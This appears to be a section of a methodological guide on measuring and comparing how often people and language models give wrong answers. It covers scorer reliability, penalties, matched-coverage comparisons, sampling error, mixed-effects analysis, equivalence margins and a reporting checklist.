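Longer answers are harder to score. The three students in Česnik and colleagues' study labeled responses of about 400 words, and the reliability of a single student's labels was only 0.61. This figure is an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in labels that reflects real differences between responses and not differences between scorers. For the average of all three students it was 0.82. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of n scorers, each with reliability r, gives the same result:

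nr / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 3 × 0.605 / (1 + 2 × 0.605) = 0.82

Using two scorers would raise the reliability of the labels from 0.61 to 0.75. Adding scorers helps only if each one reads every response. If the three students had divided the 608 responses among themselves, reliability would have stayed at 0.61.

High agreement between two scorers doesn't prove their labels are right, because both can make the same mistake, as Sadi and colleagues' scorers did with requests for clarification. A third person should settle disagreements and also check some of the answers on which the first two agreed.

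### What the counts tell a user

After scoring the answers, the researcher can compare the people and the model under different penalties for wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses k points, the people score 40 − 15k and the model scores 80 − 12k.

| Penalty k | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 80 |
| 1 | 25 | 68 |
| 3 | −5 | 44 |
| 9 | −95 | −28 |

The model scores 40 + 3k points higher, so it leads at every penalty, even though it guesses more often when it lacks the answer. At a penalty of 9, both sides score below zero, so a user would do better to consult neither.

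This table changes only how the same answers are scored. Both sides would probably decline more questions if they were told that a mistake would lose them nine points, so the scores at a penalty they did not face are only a rough guide.

Each error rate suits a different user. Errors per question asked suit someone who sends 100 questions to a help desk and acts on every answer they get. Errors per answer given suit someone reading a single answer, because they show the chance that it's wrong. Errors per question not answered correctly suit someone who can pass unanswered questions to an expert, because a question that gets a wrong answer never reaches the expert. For that user, it also matters that the people would send the expert 45 questions and the model only eight.

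### Comparing both sides at the same coverage

The people answered 55 questions and the model answered 92, so part of the difference in their error rates may come from how many questions each answered. If both rated their confidence in each answer, the researcher can match the number of answers by keeping the model's 55 most confident ones and treating the other 37 as abstentions. If two of those 55 are wrong, the model's error rate for the comparison is 2/55, or about 4%.

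| | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Wrong per 100 answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 15 | 45 | 27 |
| Model, all answers | 80 | 12 | 8 | 13 |
| Model, 55 most confident answers | 53 | 2 | 45 | 3.6 |

At the same coverage, 3.6% of the model's answers are wrong, compared with 27% of the people's. The model's remaining 37 answers, in which it was least confident, contain its other ten errors. That is also 27%, so these answers were as reliable as the people's answers on average. The comparison that had favored the people now favors the model too, because it gave wrong answers to only 2 of the 47 questions it did not answer correctly (4%), against 25% for the people. In this example, the model's confidence indicated which of its answers were doubtful, but it gave them anyway.

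The number of errors among the top 55 depends on how well the model's confidence predicts its accuracy. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the 55 would contain about seven errors, or 13%, the same rate as in the full set. A real test might fall anywhere between these results, or do worse if the model were more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

The matched figure describes what the model could do if its developer or user set a suitable confidence threshold. Someone who uses the model as it is will see all 92 answers, so the unmatched rate has to appear beside the matched one. The researcher also chose the cutoff after seeing the model's ratings, whereas the people had to decide whether to answer each question as it came. A fairer comparison sorts each side's answers by confidence and compares error rates for the top 20, the top 40 and so on. If one side has the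 lower error rate at every level, the result does not depend on the cutoff.

A model may rate 70 answers at 95% confidence, which makes it impossible to pick the top 55. The researcher can choose among the tied answers at random many times and average the results. People also differ in how many questions they answer, so an average of 55 may combine someone who answered 20 with someone who answered 90. It is better to match the model to each person separately and then average the differences.

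### How many people and how many questions

An error rate from a sample of people and questions will differ somewhat from the rate for all the people and questions the claim covers. The standard error is the typical size of this difference. For a simple average, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size.

Suppose 200 people take the test and their error rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error from sampling people is 10/√200, or about 0.7 points. Error rates vary more between questions, because almost everyone gets some questions wrong and almost nobody misses others. If the error rates of 100 questions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error from sampling questions is 20/√100, or 2.0 points. The combined standard error is √(0.7² + 2.0²), or about 2.1 points.

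| People | Questions | Standard error from people | Standard error from questions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 400 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 400 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Doubling the number of questions cuts the combined error by a quarter, while doubling the number of people hardly reduces it. Few people will answer 400 questions, but each person can answer a random subset. If 200 people each answer a random 100 of the 400, every question gets about 50 human answers.

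New questions help only if they are really different from one another. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), which compared people's and models' judgments of time, used 6,684 pairs of scenarios produced from 115 templates. It calculated uncertainty by template because scenarios built the same way tend to produce the same mistakes. The same applies to invented items. If a program makes 100 of them, ten from each of ten patterns, and items with the same pattern have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 18 unrelated items (100/(1 + 9 × 0.5)).

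The researcher should subtract the model's result from the people's error rate on each question, then average the differences. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends this pairing because it removes the variation caused by some questions being harder for everyone. In the running example, the people gave 15 wrong answers per 100 questions and the model gave 12. If the per-question differences have a standard deviation of 33 points, the standard error of the three-point gap is about 3.4. The 95% confidence interval runs from the model making ten fewer errors per 100 questions to it making four more, so a test of 100 questions is too short to show which side makes fewer errors per question asked.

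### Treating people and questions as samples

A study with 200 people and 100 questions produces 20,000 human answers. An analyst who treated all 20,000 as independent would get a standard error of 0.25 points for the human error rate, about an eighth of the correct figure. The mistake is easy to make because many statistical programs treat rows as independent by default.

Mixed-effects regression avoids it. In its simplest form, the analysis predicts the probability p that an answer is wrong:

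log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × M + person + question

M is 1 if the language model gave the answer and 0 if a person did, so b measures the difference between the model and the people. The person term is higher for people who make more mistakes, and the question term is higher for questions that cause more. Statisticians call these terms random effects, because the analysis treats the people and questions as random samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. According to *DEPART* (2026), analyses of this form are standard in the psychology of language.

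The left-hand side of the equation is the logarithm of the odds of a wrong answer, which few readers can interpret. If the person and question terms are ignored, error rates of 15% for people and 12% for the model correspond to a b of about −0.26, meaning that the odds of a wrong answer are 23% lower for the model. A published result should convert b to a difference in percentage points.

Researchers disagree about how to represent language models in such an analysis. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each model as equivalent to one human participant. This is convenient, but it assumes that models differ from one another about as much as people do. The paper also gives each question a single level of difficulty for people and models, although a trick question may fool most people and no models. The more careful analysis in *The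 Machine's Internal Clock* estimates the spread among people and among models separately, and allows the same template to be hard for one group and easy for the other.

If the claim is about one particular model, the model should be a fixed effect, meaning that the analysis estimates that model's result without generalizing to others. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends this for deliberately chosen models, while treating the questions and prompt wordings as random effects. Prompt wording should be random because users will not write the researcher's exact instructions. Running the test with five equivalent wordings shows how much the result depends on the wording used.

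### Why repeated runs and several models are not a population

Repeated runs of a model on the same test should not be counted as separate participants. Suppose a model takes a 100-question test 20 times and gets the same 12 questions wrong in every run. Treating the resulting 2,000 answers, 240 of them wrong, as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The correct figure is about 3.2 points, the standard error for 100 questions, because the last 19 runs repeated the first.

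Repeated runs serve a different purpose, which is to show whether the model fails a question every time or only occasionally. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built a benchmark around this distinction in *Humanity's First Exam*. It has 544 easy prompts, many about pictures, grouped into families of four variants. One prompt asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models got 96–98% of the prompts right on a single attempt. When a family counted only if the model got every variant right in every repeated run, their average fell to 85.8%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

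These figures also show that errors cluster. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly would get all eight answers right in even two runs of four variants only 78% of the time. The actual rate of 85.8% is higher, so the failures must be concentrated in certain families. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the researchers accounted for this in the confidence intervals by drawing whole families at random, 10,000 times, instead of single prompts.

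A confabulation study can report both the average error rate over all runs, which predicts how often a user who asks once will get a wrong answer, and the share of questions the model gets wrong at least once, which indicates how far a user can rely on it. Only the average has a simple human equivalent, since a person who sees the same question 20 times will remember it. The prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* would be a poor choice for comparing people and models. Each family started from a prompt that at least one of five models had failed in four tries, which biases the comparison against models.

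Using several models doesn't create a population either. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees, with details such as age, education and job. The employees had already filled in a 68-question survey, and the models were told to fill it in as those employees would. The models' answers varied less within a questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points compared with 1.19 for people. Given one real questionnaire and one from the typical model, a simple program could pick out the artificial one 99% of the time.

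The average of all the models' answers matched the human data less well than any single model's answers did, because averaging removed most of the differences between individuals. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the average scored 0.56, while the individual models scored between 0.59 and 0.81. Repeating the survey did not reveal the mismatch with people, because a model can consistently give answers that are unlike theirs. When 31 of the models answered for the same 30 people 20 times, most were at least as consistent as people who retake such a survey.

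The survey measured attitudes, not confabulation rates, but it shows why a researcher shouldn't compare 37 models with 37 people as if both were random samples. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and the researcher picks which models to include. Few studies include enough models to estimate how much they vary. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that its estimate of the variation among models is very imprecise because it rests on only six. Even if six models were a random sample from a normal distribution, the real standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate.

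The alternative is to make a narrower claim. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), three models rated language learners' answers. The reliability of their combined rating was 0.93 when the analysis treated the three as a sample of possible models, and 0.98 when it treated them as the only models of interest. Both figures are correct, but the higher one applies only to those three models.

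The small variation between a model's runs can also make a gap look bigger than it is. Researchers often divide a difference by a standard deviation to get an effect size. If a model's error rate is three points below the human average and people's error rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the effect size is 0.3. If the researcher instead divides by a run-to-run standard deviation of one point, the effect size is 3. The first figure is more informative because it shows how the model compares with individual people. If people's error rates follow a bell curve, about 38% of people make fewer errors than the model.

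### Deciding in advance how large a difference matters

A study that finds no significant difference between people and a model hasn't shown that they are equally good, because it may have been too small to detect one. To show that two error rates are practically the same, the researcher has to choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter to the person using the result, and then show that the real difference is very probably smaller.

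The margin should depend on how much harm errors do. If an office handles 10,000 questions a year and each wrong answer takes an hour to fix, a difference of three percentage points in the error rate adds 300 hours of work a year. A manager might ignore 300 hours but not 1,000. For questions about drug doses, the margin would have to be much smaller. Researchers must set the margin before they see any results, since otherwise they can pick one that produces the conclusion they want.

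The table shows what four possible results would mean with a margin of three points. The gap is the people's errors per 100 questions minus the model's.

| 95% confidence interval for the gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −4 to 10 | Undecided |
| 0.5 to 5.5 | The model makes fewer errors, but perhaps too few to matter |
| −1.5 to 2 | Practically the same |
| 4 to 8 | The model makes fewer errors, by enough to matter |

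The first row is the running example with 100 questions, and the second is the same three-point gap with 1,000. Showing equivalence also takes a long test. With 200 people and the standard deviations used above, even an observed gap of exactly zero would need about 600 questions for the whole interval to fit within three points of zero. (Many researchers use a 90% interval for this purpose, which requires somewhat fewer.)

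An employer may only need to show that the model isn't much worse than the staff. Then only the lower end of the interval matters, and it has to be above −3. The second, third and fourth results would all pass.

The researcher should also name one main measure in advance. There are three error rates, several penalties and a choice of coverage levels, so someone who tries every combination will probably find one that favors the humans and another that favors the model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė set a good example by fixing their analysis plan before they sent the first question to a model and listing what they added afterwards.

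### What to report

Published comparisons often omit the details a reader needs to judge them. Of the 49 reports with a human baseline in Kang and colleagues' audit, 47 gave a human score, but only one gave the resolution of the screens people viewed the pictures on. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three AI developers' reports against the STREAM standard and found that the developers reported sample questions and test conditions poorly.

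STREAM covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, but most of its requirements apply to any comparison of models with people. The checklist below adapts them to confabulation and adds the margin, the full counts and the matched results.

- The claim: which people, which model and what kind of question it covers, plus the main measure and the equivalence margin, with the date the researchers fixed them.
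- The questions: how many of each kind, where they came from, how the researchers selected them and checked the key, and at least one example with a human answer and a model answer.
- The people: how many, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited, paid and supervised them, how long they had, and how many the researchers excluded and why.
- The model: its exact version and settings, the full prompt, any tools, the limit on output and the number of runs per question.
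- The conditions: the instructions and penalty that each side saw, and every difference between the two tests.
- The scoring: the definition of a false claim, the number of scorers and their qualifications, whether they knew the source of each answer, how often they agreed, and how they settled disagreements.
- Any automated judge: its version and prompt, and its agreement with human scorers on the people's answers and on the model's answers separately.
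- The counts: right, partly right and wrong answers and abstentions for each side, with the number of abstentions that contain a false claim.
- The results: error rates with confidence intervals, an explanation of what the analysis treated as a sample, and the comparison at matched coverage.

If privacy allows, the researchers should also publish a file with one row per answer, showing the respondent, the question, the reply, the score and the stated confidence. Anyone who prefers a different error rate, penalty or margin can then recalculate the result without repeating the study.
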